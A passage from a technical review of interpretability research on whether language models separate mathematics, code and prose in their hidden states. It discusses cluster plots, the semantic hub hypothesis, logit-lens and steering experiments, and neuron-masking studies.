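If the model represents the difference in subject the same way in every form, $\delta_{\text{prose}}$, $\delta_{\text{formula}}$ and $\delta_{\text{program}}$ should point in similar directions. A cosine similarity near 0 between $\delta_{\text{prose}}$ and $\delta_{\text{program}}$ would mean that the direction separating the subjects in prose is unrelated to the one separating them in programs. Shared symbols could also make the directions similar, so both columns contain numbers. Repeating the calculation on averaged word embeddings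 and on an untrained model would show how much of the similarity comes from words alone.

A second test is to train a probe to recognise arithmetic in prose and formulas, then apply it to programs. Kisako and colleagues ran a similar test when they applied a probe trained on language and equations to the word problems in GSM8K, and the probe classified them as language.

Separate sources are still necessary, because a person or model that writes all the examples will have its own writing habits. With three datasets per domain, the researcher could train the probe on two from each domain and test it on the third, then repeat with a different dataset held out. The number of independent sources matters more than the number of texts, because thousands of problems from GSM8K still share one set of habits. Using several sources does not fix the regression method, however. If each dataset still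 belongs to one domain, removing every dataset's average also removes the domain's average.

Each check addresses a different explanation:

| Check | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Whether chance or a faulty procedure explains the accuracy | Any real difference between the datasets |
| Word counts | How much vocabulary explains | Formatting and word order |
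| Untrained model | How much the input explains without training | Whether training taught the model about subject or format |
| Unseen datasets | Whether the result depends on one dataset's habits | Habits common to a whole domain, such as brackets in code |
| The same problem in several forms | Whether a difference in subject survives a change of form | How well the result holds for naturally written texts |

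A crossed design also limits which texts can be studied, because some can't sensibly take every form. Devbunova rewrote only the chat messages that suited a benchmark template. A sample of problems that work equally well as prose, formulas and programs would leave out most news articles, long proofs and large software projects.

Code also poses a problem that better matching can't solve, because its form is part of what makes it code. A sorting function and an English description of sorting have the same subject, but only the function is a program. If code no longer separates from other text once the researcher controls for form, the original separation was still real, but it reflected a difference in notation and should be described that way.

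## Can domains form separate clusters and still share meaning?

A program and an English sentence can describe the same task, so a model could represent both their difference in form and their shared meaning. A plot coloured by domain would show the difference in form but could easily hide the shared meaning.

### A domain part and a content part

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, one for the domain and one for the task.

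| | Add up a list | Find the largest number |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | (10, 1) | (10, −1) |
| Code | (−10, 1) | (−10, −1) |

A plot of these points shows two tight clusters, one for each domain. The two tasks within a domain are 2 units apart, while each task is 20 units from the same task in the other domain. The silhouette score is 0.90 when the points are grouped by domain and −0.45 when they are grouped by task, which looks like evidence that the tasks are not represented.

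The average for mathematics is (10, 0) and the average for code is (−10, 0). Subtracting each domain's average from its own points leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1) in both domains, so the points for matching tasks coincide exactly.

Even before the subtraction, each point's nearest neighbour in the other domain is the matching task. The distance to it is 20, and the distance to the other task is

$$\sqrt{20^2 + 2^2} \approx 20.1$$

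If the clusters were 10 cm apart on the page, the right match would be half a millimetre closer than the wrong one, a difference too small to see.

Subtracting averages removes the domain label, as the previous section explained, which is useful here because it lets us examine what remains. Matching tasks may not line up afterwards. If code stored the task along a third axis, the points would be (10, ±1, 0) for mathematics and (−10, 0, ±1) for code. The two clusters would look much the same, but after the subtraction each mathematics task would be equally far from both code tasks.

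### Gaps between groups in trained models

Researchers who study models of images and text call such a gap the modality gap. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), UMAP plots show images and their captions in two completely separate regions, although the training rewards the model for matching each image to its caption. *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning* (2024) defines the gap as the distance between the centres of the two groups. It separately defines the groups as perfectly matched if every item is more similar to its true partner than to any other candidate. The example above has a gap of 20 and is perfectly matched.

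Subtracting averages can reveal shared content in real data. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) scored how strongly single words in a translation model cluster by concept rather than by language. The score rose from 1.15 for the original vectors to 1.76 after subtracting one overall average, and to 2.46 after subtracting each language's own average instead. However, *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) found that the difference in averages explains most of the gap between images and text, but not the whole mismatch between the two groups.

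*AIProver* (2026) offers a closer case for mathematics and code. It describes a system that translates mathematics from English into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The study took 150 theorems with proofs, each written in both languages, and used the last layer's hidden states to find the Lean version of each English text. Guessing would find the right version 0.7% of the time.

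| Model | Cosine similarity, true pairs | Cosine similarity, other pairs | Right match ranked first | The same after subtracting averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1% | 1% |
| Fine-tuned on translation | 0.13 | 0.12 | 1% | 0% |
| Also trained to align the pairs | 0.75 | 0.32 | 100% | 100% |
| After further reinforcement learning | 0.64 | 0.31 | 90% | 99% |

English and Lean can form separate clusters whether or not their content matches. In PCA plots of the first two models, they form separate clouds, and subtracting the averages reveals no matching content. Reinforcement learning pushed the aligned model's English and Lean vectors apart again, but it shifted all the Lean vectors in roughly the same way, so subtracting the averages restored almost every match.

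The gap can also make similarity scores misleading. When the researchers replaced each Lean theorem and proof with an empty statement, the English text was closer to the empty version than to the real one every time in the original model's vectors. After they subtracted the averages, this happened only about half the time, as it would by chance.

These results provide little evidence about the middle layers, because the last layer's states mostly reflect the next token, and the text that follows an English proof differs from the text that follows a Lean file. The successful models had also received training that rewarded matching, so they show that a model can have both a gap and shared content, but not that ordinary training produces both.

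### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that ordinary training leads models to share meaning across kinds of data. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that a central "hub" in the brain combines information from regions specialised for sight, sound and so on. According to the hypothesis, the early layers map different kinds of input into a common space, the middle layers work in that space, and the late layers turn the result into the required form. Texts with the same meaning should therefore be close together in the middle layers, whether they are in Chinese, English, Python or arithmetic notation.

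"Close" here is relative. Let $x$ be an expression in digits, $y$ the same expression in English words, and $u$ an unrelated expression in English words. The hypothesis predicts

$$\text{sim}(h_x, h_y) > \text{sim}(h_x, h_u)$$

where sim is cosine similarity. Both $y$ and $u$ are in English, so any general gap between English and digits affects both sides about equally. In the example of the two tasks, the test passes because 20 is less than 20.1, and it would still pass if the clusters were 2,000 units apart. Passing the test is therefore compatible with a plot that shows completely separate domains.

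A second prediction is that the common space is easiest to interpret through the language that dominated training, usually English. To test this, Wu and colleagues used the **logit lens**, a method that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix $U$, which normally scores next tokens from the final hidden state, to the hidden state from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

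$$p^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\big(U h^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "and" scores 2 points higher than "3" at some layer, the lens makes "and" $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as "3".

On Chinese text, from about layer 17 of Llama-3 until layer 31, the lens gave the English translation of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese word itself. The method needs no training, but a model's training does not require its middle layers to be readable this way. In BLOOM, a multilingual model without one dominant language, the closest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning, yet translated sentences still passed the similarity test.

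### Arithmetic in digits and in words

Wu and colleagues wrote 1,123 simple sums and products both in digits and in English words, such as "5+3" and "five plus three". They compared every expression in digits with every expression in words and sorted the pairs into three buckets:

- **Exact translations**, such as "5+3" and "five plus three" (1,123 pairs).
- **Different expressions with the same value**, such as "5+3" and "two plus six" (13,293 pairs).
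- **Expressions with different values** (1,247,836 pairs).

Exact translations were the most similar. Wu and colleagues note that this is expected, because the embedding of "5" is already close to that of "five", and a simple average of word embeddings would give the same result. The second bucket is more informative because its pairs were also more similar than pairs with different values.

Two details weaken this result. The last two counts add up to 1,123 × 1,123, which is every possible pair, so the count for the second bucket must include the exact translations. If the bucket's average similarity includes them too, they make up 8% of the bucket and raise its score. Sums with the same value also tend to look alike, because the second number has only one digit and so the first numbers of two equal sums can differ by at most 8. For example, "47+2" has the same value as "forty-five plus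 four", and both begin with a number in the forties.

Another of their experiments controls for shared words much better. It compares sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a logical notation that records who sold what to whom. For 2,233 sentences, Wu and colleagues swapped the two names in the notation, which changes the meaning but keeps every word. The sentences were still closer to the correct versions than to the swapped ones, although BLOOM did little better than chance.

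The logit lens gave a less clear result for arithmetic than for Chinese. When Llama-3 had to predict a number, the digit and the English word had similar probabilities until around layer 25, after which the digit became more probable. A PCA plot of 100 such predictions shows the hidden states passing through the region of the English number words before reaching the digits. But Wu and colleagues fitted the plot's axes to the output vectors of 20 number tokens, so it shows only the directions that distinguish those tokens.

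### English words inside Python code

For code, Wu and colleagues applied the logit lens to 974 short Python programs. In one program, two nested loops go through the same list, and the next line checks that they have not reached the same element. Before that line, the most probable token in Llama-2's middle layers was "except", as if the code were a sentence that continued "except if they are equal".

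They then tested two patterns systematically. The first was the comma in a list such as `[1.0, 2.0, 3.0]`, where an English speaker might say "and". At 6,923 such commas, "and" was more probable than the actual next token in the middle layers, but less probable in the final layers. "And" was also more probable than "or" and "not". However, "and" is a more common word than either, so the lens might give it a higher probability in many places. Measuring its probability at other points in the code would show whether it is higher at these commas than elsewhere.

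The second pattern concerned the values that a program passes to a function. For example, Python's `range` function takes a start, an end (which Python calls "stop") and a step, but programmers usually write only numbers or variables for these. Across 540 arguments, representations in the early and middle layers were closer to the argument's name than to the expression in the program. This shows that the model represents the role of a value before its exact form. It is weaker evidence that the model represents the role in English, because "start" and "end" are common in code too. For functions defined in the same program, the model could also have copied the name from earlier in the text.

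### Changing arithmetic and code with English words

To test whether the resemblance to English words affects the output, Wu and colleagues changed the hidden states directly.

In the arithmetic test, the model completed sums such as "4=1+3". The vector added at the final plus sign was the difference between the states that represent "two" and "three", calculated from English sentences. It was meant to make the model write 2 instead of 3 and then add "+1" to keep the sum correct, giving "4=1+2+1". With the vector at its most effective strength, this worked for more than 90% of 846 sums.

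This is good evidence that a direction taken from English also works on digits. The added "+1" is weaker evidence, because a correction is a natural continuation once the model has written "4=1+2". Wu and colleagues also made the change at layer 25 of Llama-3 and layer 30 of Llama-2, which are late layers in the 32-layer versions they mainly studied, whereas the hypothesis is about middle layers.

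The code test used two Python expressions that mean the same thing, `range(end)` and `range(0, end)`. Wu and colleagues took 159 places where a program used the short form and, at layer 17, added the difference between the output vectors of "start" and "end" after the opening bracket. As they increased the strength of the intervention, up to 67% of the outputs changed to the long form. They ran this test only on Llama-2, because Llama-3 usually wrote the long form without intervention.

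Both tests concern single tokens in short, predictable contexts. They show that mathematics, code and English share some directions that affect the output. They do not test whether a whole program shares a representation with a description of what it does, which matters more for plots with one point per text.

### Programs and their descriptions

Wu and colleagues did not use programs and their descriptions as matched pairs because, they explain in a footnote, the correspondence was often too abstract and inexact to produce similar representations. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) also notes that Wu and colleagues tested only a few targeted cases for code. The footnote is evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, in which any two texts with the same meaning end up close together.

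Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) ran a larger test in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*. They took 961 competitive programming problems, each with an English description and solutions in up to 11 programming languages, and ran these texts through three models trained on code. They averaged the hidden states of each text's tokens, focusing on the layer halfway through each model.

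Diera and colleagues first found that raw similarity scores can mislead. Two randomly chosen programs had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.74 at every layer of every model, because all the vectors point in roughly the same direction. Program length could also skew the comparison. Solutions averaged about 280 characters in Python and 1,700 in Rust, and in one model the correlation between a programming language's average solution length and its similarity to English reached an absolute value of 0.96. The researchers therefore subtracted the average vector and compared only programs of 200 to 800 characters.

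With these controls, Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript were closest to English, while Java, C, C++ and Go were furthest away. Shared words do not explain this order, because Java shared the most words with the descriptions. But this comparison paired programs with random descriptions, so it shows which languages resemble English in general, not whether a program resembles its own description.

Diera and colleagues tested that more directly with a retrieval task. They ranked 100 programs by similarity to an English description and noted the position of the correct one. Their score was mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by that position. It is 1 if the correct program always comes first and about 0.05 for random guessing. Before ranking, they centred the vectors and used other problems to learn a rotation that aligned English and the target language with another programming language.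 The best score was 0.141, with Ruby as that other language. Matching programs with one another worked better, scoring up to 0.221.

The models' middle layers therefore contain some content common to a program and its description, but averaged vectors recover it poorly, even with methods that do more than subtract averages. Competition problems are a hard test because their descriptions often present the task through a story and specify input formats. The additional training that turns a model into an assistant also helped, raising the average score for English descriptions from 0.132 to 0.164 in one model. Diera and colleagues call their findings compatible with the semantic hub hypothesis, but they did not intervene in the models to test it.

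The evidence for shared content is stronger within code. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) describes "concept layers" in the middle of two models, where renaming a program's variables changes its representation little. Syntactic details were also harder to read from these layers and became easier to read again in later layers, since a model needs them to write valid code.

### Features active on both mathematics and code

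Another approach is to break hidden states into parts and see which parts the domains share. A **sparse autoencoder** is a small network that researchers train to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each direction $d_i$ is called a feature, and it is active on a token if its coefficient $f_i$ is large enough. A feature active on both an equation and the matching line of code would be direct evidence that the two share content.

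Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, studied about 16,000 features from layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2b. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and counted how often each pair of features was active in the same 256-token block. When they used these counts to divide the features into two groups, one group was mainly active on mathematics and code and the other on English prose. With three groups, mathematics and code stayed together, while the prose group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

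The groups also occupied different regions of the full space. A linear classifier predicted a feature's group from its direction 74 standard deviations better than from random directions.

This arrangement differs from the plots by Dong and colleagues, in which code overlapped with chat while mathematics stood apart. Li and colleagues plotted features, whereas Dong and colleagues plotted texts. The kind of mathematics may matter as well. Word problems from GSM8K read like ordinary English, but pages of equations share digits, brackets and variable names with code. Features for those symbols could group mathematics with code without any overlap in meaning.

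The grouping also doesn't show how many features are active on both domains, and that number would depend heavily on which features are counted. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared texts on the same topic in different forms. In Gemma 2 9B, the features specialised for each form overlapped by only 18%, but the 20 most active features overlapped by 60%. Specialised features are bound to overlap little, and the most active ones may respond to almost any text. A useful test would compare the overlap for matching tasks with the overlap for unrelated tasks in the same two domains.

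The learned features also vary between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, autoencoders with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. A count from a single autoencoder could therefore change with retraining.

### Shared directions or separate ones

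The main alternative to a semantic hub is that each domain has its own region and its own directions for content. Separate regions fit both views, although the arithmetic and language regions that Kisako and colleagues found are often read as support for the alternative. The table shows which observations could distinguish the two views.

| Observation | If domains share directions for content | If each domain has its own |
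|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters, or a perfect probe for domain | Possible | Expected |
| Matching tasks are closest after subtracting each domain's average | Expected | Not expected |
| Matching tasks line up only after a learned rotation | Not expected | Possible, if the domains arrange tasks alike |
| A probe trained to recognise a task in mathematics also works on code | Expected | Not expected |
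| A vector taken from one domain has the intended effect in another | Expected | Not expected |

An ordinary domain plot can provide only the first observation. The interventions by Wu and colleagues are the best evidence for shared directions, at least for numbers and a few common words. For whole programs and descriptions, the low retrieval scores suggest that most of what distinguishes one text from another is not shared, or that averaging over tokens hides it. Both views could be partly right, with shared directions for some content and separate ones for the rest.

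Comparing layers would also test the hub hypothesis. If it is right, matching tasks should be easiest to find in the middle layers, which Skean and colleagues describe as compressed, and harder to find near the input and output. The domains could still stay separate at every layer. A researcher could measure both using the crossed design from the previous section, with each task written as a formula and as a program. At every layer, one score would record how far apart the domains are, and another how often a formula's nearest program, after subtracting the averages, is the one for the same task.

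## Does the model use the separation between domains?

Even an exact measurement of the distance between mathematics and code would not show whether the model uses that separation. The hidden states may differ by domain, and a program outside the model may be able to use the difference, for example to sort incoming questions, even if the model's own later layers do not.

In the previous section's two-number example, the first number, $d$, gave the domain (10 or −10) and the second, $c$, gave the task. Suppose the later layers turn them into a score for the next token:

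$$\text{score} = w_d\, d + w_c\, c$$

If $w_d = 0$, the domain has no effect on the output, although a probe can identify it every time and a plot shows two separate clusters. If $w_d = 0.1$, the domain shifts the score by 1 in either direction. The plot is the same in both cases, because it does not depend on the weights of the later layers.

### What an intervention has to show

To test whether the model uses a difference between domains, researchers have to intervene, for example by steering the model or disabling part of it. Almost any large change damages a language model, so they also need a control of equal size, such as a random vector of the same length or the same number of randomly chosen neurons. In the steering test on reasoning types described earlier, random vectors alone corrected nearly a third of the wrong answers.

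A change that harms mathematics but barely affects code is still weak evidence that the model uses the separation between domains, because the mathematics test may be more sensitive to errors at each step. Suppose the change lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 95% in both domains. Accuracy on one-step code questions falls by 4 points, but accuracy on ten-step word problems falls from about 90% to 60%.

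Neuropsychologists deal with this problem by looking for a **double dissociation**. Here, that would be one change that harms mathematics and spares code, and a second that does the reverse. If the mathematics test were merely more fragile, the second change should harm it too.

### Choosing a model by the domain of the question

Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, tested whether an outside program can use domain information. They ran questions on mathematics, biomedicine, law and humanities through Gemma-2B, Phi-3-mini, Llama 2 7B and Mistral-7B. At each layer, they reduced the last-token state to one number, the standard deviation of its $D$ entries:

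$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}(h_j - \bar h)^2} = \sqrt{\frac{\|h\|^2}{D} - \bar h^2}$$

They call the series of these numbers from the first layer to the last a trace. Traces from the same domain grouped together, although mathematics and biomedicine overlapped. In Llama 2, only law stood out at first glance.

A trace does not show where a hidden state lies. The average entry $\bar h$ is usually small, so the standard deviation is close to the vector's length divided by $\sqrt{D}$. For example, $h$ and $-h$ have the same trace although they point in opposite directions. The hidden states of two domains could therefore lie far apart in a plot and have identical traces, or point the same way and have different traces.

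Something other than subject may also cause the grouping, since a hidden state's length depends partly on the token and its position. To test the traces, Hipolito Garcia and colleagues used 12 datasets from three of the domains, with various prompt templates. In Phi-3-mini, the traces varied in the first half of the layers and settled from layer 16 on. This makes it less likely that one dataset or template produced the pattern. But the researchers did not match the texts for length or rescale the vectors. Their law questions included court and European Union documents, which tend to be much longer than word problems.

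They then trained a small neural network on the traces of 4,000 questions and used it to choose between three versions of Phi-3-mini. It sent mathematics questions to a version fine-tuned on mathematics, biomedical questions to a medical version, and the rest to the original model. They report an average accuracy of 39.5% on six benchmarks, a 12.3% relative improvement over the 35.2% from always using the version assigned to each benchmark's domain.

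Almost all of the gain came from mathematics. Accuracy rose from 40.0% to 56.0% on GSM8K and from 5.7% to 14.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, fell from 68.3% to 66.5%.

This gain must come from GSM8K problems that the classifier didn't send to the mathematics version. If it had correctly labelled every problem as mathematics, it would have scored the same 40.0% as that version. A competing classifier, trained on the text of the questions, scored 39.5%, so it probably sent nearly all the problems to the mathematics version. It may have scored lower because it identified the domain more accurately. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned versions had overfitted to their training data.

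So the traces helped with choosing a model, but perhaps not because they identified the domain. The experiment also didn't change the model's hidden states, so it can't show whether Phi-3-mini uses the information.

### Setting single dimensions to zero

*Embracing Anisotropy* does change the hidden states. It studies massive activations, dimensions with far larger values than the rest. For biology questions in Gemma-2-2b, the largest dimension had an average size of 115, compared with 1.17 across all 2,304 dimensions. The paper proposes that such dimensions specialise in particular subjects.

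The paper's evidence includes the t-SNE plots of school subjects mentioned earlier. Its example prompts begin by naming the subject, such as "high school biology", so the clusters that appear as early as layer 2 may reflect little more than that phrase. Dimension 334, the largest for both biology and mathematics, had high values on the words "biology" and "mathematics" themselves.

In the masking experiment, the researchers set one dimension at a time to zero in every layer and tested the model on 50 questions from each of 57 MMLU subjects. Zeroing the dimension that reduced accuracy most in each subject lowered Gemma's average accuracy by 14.6 points, from 56.5% to 42.0%. Qwen3-8B's average fell by 51.3 points, to 22.0%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so Qwen3 had probably stopped giving usable answers rather than lost knowledge of one subject.

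The loss is also exaggerated because the researchers chose the most harmful of 2,304 dimensions to mask using the same 50 questions on which they measured it. When they ranked dimensions by size on separate questions, masking the top one lowered Gemma's score by 11.4 points.

To test whether the loss is specific to a subject, the researchers compared a dimension from the subject being tested with one of equal rank from another subject chosen at random. This control is sensible because both dimensions have unusually large values.

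| Rank of the masked dimension | Loss when it came from the tested subject | Loss when it came from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.2 points | 1.9 points |
| 5 | 3.4 points | 1.9 points |
| 10 | 3.4 points | 1.8 points |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 0.2 points |

The loss is therefore partly specific. But the comparison omits the top two ranks, and masking the top one caused the largest loss. Masking dimension 334 could hardly affect only biology or only mathematics, since it ranks first for both. The figures are also averages over all subjects, so they don't establish a double dissociation between any two.

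In the same paper, steering Gemma along the large dimensions raised average accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with 1.5 points for steering along all dimensions. Both figures are the best results from several settings. The steering vector pointed from wrong answers to right ones within a subject, not from one subject to another, so this experiment does not test the separation between subjects.

### Neurons for code and neurons for school subjects

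The clearest case of information that is present without an obvious use comes from Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*. They studied neurons, the individual units inside each MLP, in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each neuron $n$ they calculated how much of its activity belonged to each domain $d$:

$$\text{share}_{d,n} = \frac{M_{d,n}}{\sum_{k} M_{k,n}}$$

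Here $M_{d,n}$ is the neuron's average activity on texts from domain $d$. With four domains, a neuron equally active on all of them has a 25% share for each.

They ran the analysis once with four groups of school subjects and once with English, code, Spanish and Chinese. Each time, they zeroed the 2% of neurons that most favoured one domain, measured the damage to every domain, and subtracted the damage from zeroing an equal number of random neurons.

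| | School subjects | Languages and code |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a share above 60% | None of 939,008 | 0.65% to 1.14% |
| Average damage to the matching domain | 0.12 to 0.18 in accuracy | 1.82 to 3.37 nats |
| Average damage to the other domains | 0.03 to 0.08 in accuracy | −0.06 to 0.01 nats |

A loss of 1.82 nats means the model gives the correct next token about a sixth of its former probability, and a loss of 3.37 nats means about a twenty-ninth. Masking the neurons for one language, or for code, caused losses of this size on matching texts and barely affected the others. This is a double dissociation between code and English in text prediction.

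School subjects showed no such pattern, although a linear probe could identify the subject more than 85% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues call the damage flat and report that, for three of the four subjects, removing neurons caused losses of similar size across all subjects. The fourth, elementary science, had neurons whose removal harmed all subjects. Taken at face value, however, the averages show more damage to the matching subject than to the others, by a factor of up to 2.4.

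The researchers conclude that a model develops separate neurons only where its training texts differ at the level of tokens. Biology and physics questions are both in ordinary English, so training on them changes much the same parameters. This fits the results, but the researchers did not vary the training data to test it. They also identified relevant neurons by how active each one was, and acknowledge that other methods might find some that this one misses.

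A test on GSM8K, a benchmark of maths word problems, links mathematics to code. Masking the neurons that favoured Python code lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points more than masking random neurons did.

| Masked neurons | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 37.3% | 40.7% |
| Random | 36.0% | 29.3% | 34.0% |
| English | 37.3% | 16.0% | 32.0% |
| Code | 18.7% | 5.3% | 18.0% |

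With only 150 problems, each figure has a standard error of up to 4 points, and Qwen's score rose by 5 points after random masking. The effect of masking the code neurons is too large and too consistent to be such noise. However, Armstrong and colleagues did not look for neurons specific to mathematics or test whether masking them harms performance on code.

The result suggests that domains can be far apart in a plot without being independent. In the plots by Dong and colleagues, GSM8K questions stood apart from code, while code overlapped with chat. Yet in these newer models, solving GSM8K problems depended more on code neurons than on English ones.

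In a pilot experiment, Armstrong and colleagues gave the models complete multiple-choice questions and found that the last-token states clustered by the letter the model was about to answer. They therefore removed the answer options and averaged over tokens. Without these changes, a last-token plot coloured by subject could have looked mixed even though the subject was easy to recover from the question.

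### When a neuron's label is misleading

A neuron that is most active on one domain may affect performance on another. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, disabling the neurons specific to Python in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on JavaScript by 77.6%. The same experiment had a negligible effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Disabling JavaScript neurons in Llama improved its performance on Python. Disabling C++ neurons lowered performance on Java in both models, by 35.8% and 23.6%, which the paper attributes to the similar syntax of the two languages.

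Mathematical ability may also be spread over many parameters. *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026) identified math-specific parameters in a one-billion-parameter Llama model and removed random portions of them. The loss grew roughly in proportion to the number removed, and which ones were removed mattered little. Masking one dimension or a handful of neurons could therefore miss a dependence on domain.

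### Arithmetic, logic and code in larger models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons by their effect on the answer instead of their activity. (This is a different group from the one behind *TRACE*.) They used 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". For each neuron, they calculated

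$$(z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{alternative}}) \times \text{gradient}$$

where $z$ is the neuron's activity and the gradient measures how strongly the answer depends on it. A neuron gets a high score only if the detail changes its activity and the activity changes the answer.

For each task, the researchers took the top 0.1% of neurons and set them to their values on the alternative prompt while the model worked on a different task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

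Language and formal reasoning clearly rely on largely separate neurons. Disturbing the neurons for grammar and word-meaning tasks lowered scores on other language tasks by 20.4 points and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5. Disturbing the neurons for formal reasoning lowered scores on other formal tasks by 32.0 points and on tasks in other domains by 3.0. Language tasks lost only 0.4 points from disturbing neurons that belong to the other domains.

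But "formal reasoning" combines nine arithmetic tasks, four logic tasks and seven code or algorithm tasks. These tasks shared many neurons, so the study supports a split between language and formal reasoning but does not test for a split between mathematics and code.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the method. Using values from the alternative prompt pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, and in Qwen2.5-32B this lowered scores on formal tasks by 32.9 points. The drop was 8.0 points when the researchers used each neuron's average value and 6.2 when they set the neurons to zero. The damage was still about nine to thirteen times as large within formal reasoning as outside it. Selecting more neurons made the effect less specific to a domain. Over all domains in the same model, changing the top 5% lowered scores by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 across domains.

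Han and colleagues also found separate neurons for physical and social reasoning, although those tasks are all in ordinary English. This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' claim that domains have separate neurons only when their tokens differ. The use of larger models may explain some of the disagreement, but how the neurons were selected probably matters too, because a neuron can carry the detail that decides an answer without being unusually active across its domain as a whole.

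This selection method also limits what we can conclude about plots from the study. Suppose a neuron's activity is the sum of a part common to all arithmetic prompts and a part that depends on the numbers. Both prompts in a pair are arithmetic, so the common part cancels in $z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{alternative}}$. But the common part is what would move all arithmetic prompts away from prose in a plot. Han and colleagues therefore show that the model uses different neurons to work out answers in different domains, but they do not test the difference between domain averages.

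In their arithmetic tasks, problems written in digits and in words drew on largely the same neurons, whereas in the smaller models studied by Kisako and colleagues, a probe on hidden states separated the two formats perfectly. A model may therefore use much the same components to solve problems that fall in separate clusters.

### Interventions that fail in another domain

The previous section treated a probe that works across domains as evidence that the domains share directions for content. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* why this evidence is weaker than a successful intervention.

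They studied hierarchies such as Paris, France and Europe in five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For each domain they learned a linear map from an item's hidden state to the hidden state of the category above it, and derived a vector for every category. They tested whether the vectors could identify an item's category, and whether adding or subtracting them could change the model's answer. For the prompt "Paris is part of", they subtracted the vector for France, added the one for Germany, and checked whether Germany became more probable than France.

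Within a domain, both tests often worked. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors identified the right category 52% to 93% of the time and changed the answer 35% to 67% of the time. Maps learned in one domain still identified categories fairly well in many others, but they changed answers far less often, and for some pairs of domains the interventions almost never worked.

For example, suppose the hidden states for organisms record the category on two axes, the later layers use only the second, and a vector learned from locations points along the first. The vector can identify an organism's category because the first axis contains that information. But adding it to the hidden state doesn't change the second axis, so the answer stays the same.

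Sakata and colleagues found that the information lay mostly within 150 to 250 dimensions, out of several thousand. These subspaces differed between domains, but the categories were arranged similarly inside them. None of the five domains was mathematics or code, so the results don't show how those two are related. They do mean that even if a probe trained on mathematics works on code, this isn't enough to establish that the model uses the same direction for both.

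### Do mixture-of-experts models send domains to different experts?

Mixture-of-experts models allow a more direct test, because each layer contains a linear classifier of its own. This component, called the router, gives every expert a score based on the hidden state $x$ and sends the token to the experts with the highest scores:

$$s_i = w_i \cdot x$$

If the average hidden states for code and prose differ by a vector $\delta$, expert $i$'s average scores for them differ by $w_i \cdot \delta$. The model is using the separation when this difference changes which experts receive the tokens.

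The evidence is against a simple arrangement with one expert per domain. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find, for each expert, the 20 features that best predicted which tokens it would receive. They sorted these features into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert handled a single domain, its features should fall into one cluster. On average they fell into 11.3 clusters in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for random features, so the experts had some thematic focus, but a loose one. The method may exaggerate the variety, because it assigns each feature to at most one expert, even if several experts respond to it.

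Lasy and colleagues also report that each expert received tokens from the different text sources in close to the same proportions as in the whole collection. One reason may be that developers train these models to spread tokens evenly over the experts. If a training batch consists mostly of code, the router has to send code to many experts to keep the load balanced.

Experts can still favour one domain. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) identified such experts and checked them on new text. As a group, their share of their own domain's tokens was 3.7 to 26.0 percentage points higher than their share of other domains' tokens. This agrees with the *EMO* results described earlier.

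Much of this preference may concern notation. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) labelled all 128 experts in one layer, and the labels include Python indentation, LaTeX notation, and punctuation in both code and formulas. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that an expert active on LaTeX mathematics mainly promoted closing brackets and other tokens needed to complete an expression, and described the expert's role as primarily syntactic. A model could therefore use the difference between mathematics and prose to close brackets correctly without using it to reason about mathematics.

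### Testing the difference that a plot shows

None of these experiments removes the difference between the average hidden states for mathematics and code, which often makes the two clusters visible in a plot. Code neurons matter for GSM8K, but we cannot infer from this whether the position of a cluster matters.

A researcher could test this by taking the unit vector $u$ that points from the code average to the mathematics average, with $m$ as the midpoint between them, and replacing each hidden state with

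$$h' = h - \big((h - m)\cdot u\big)\,u$$

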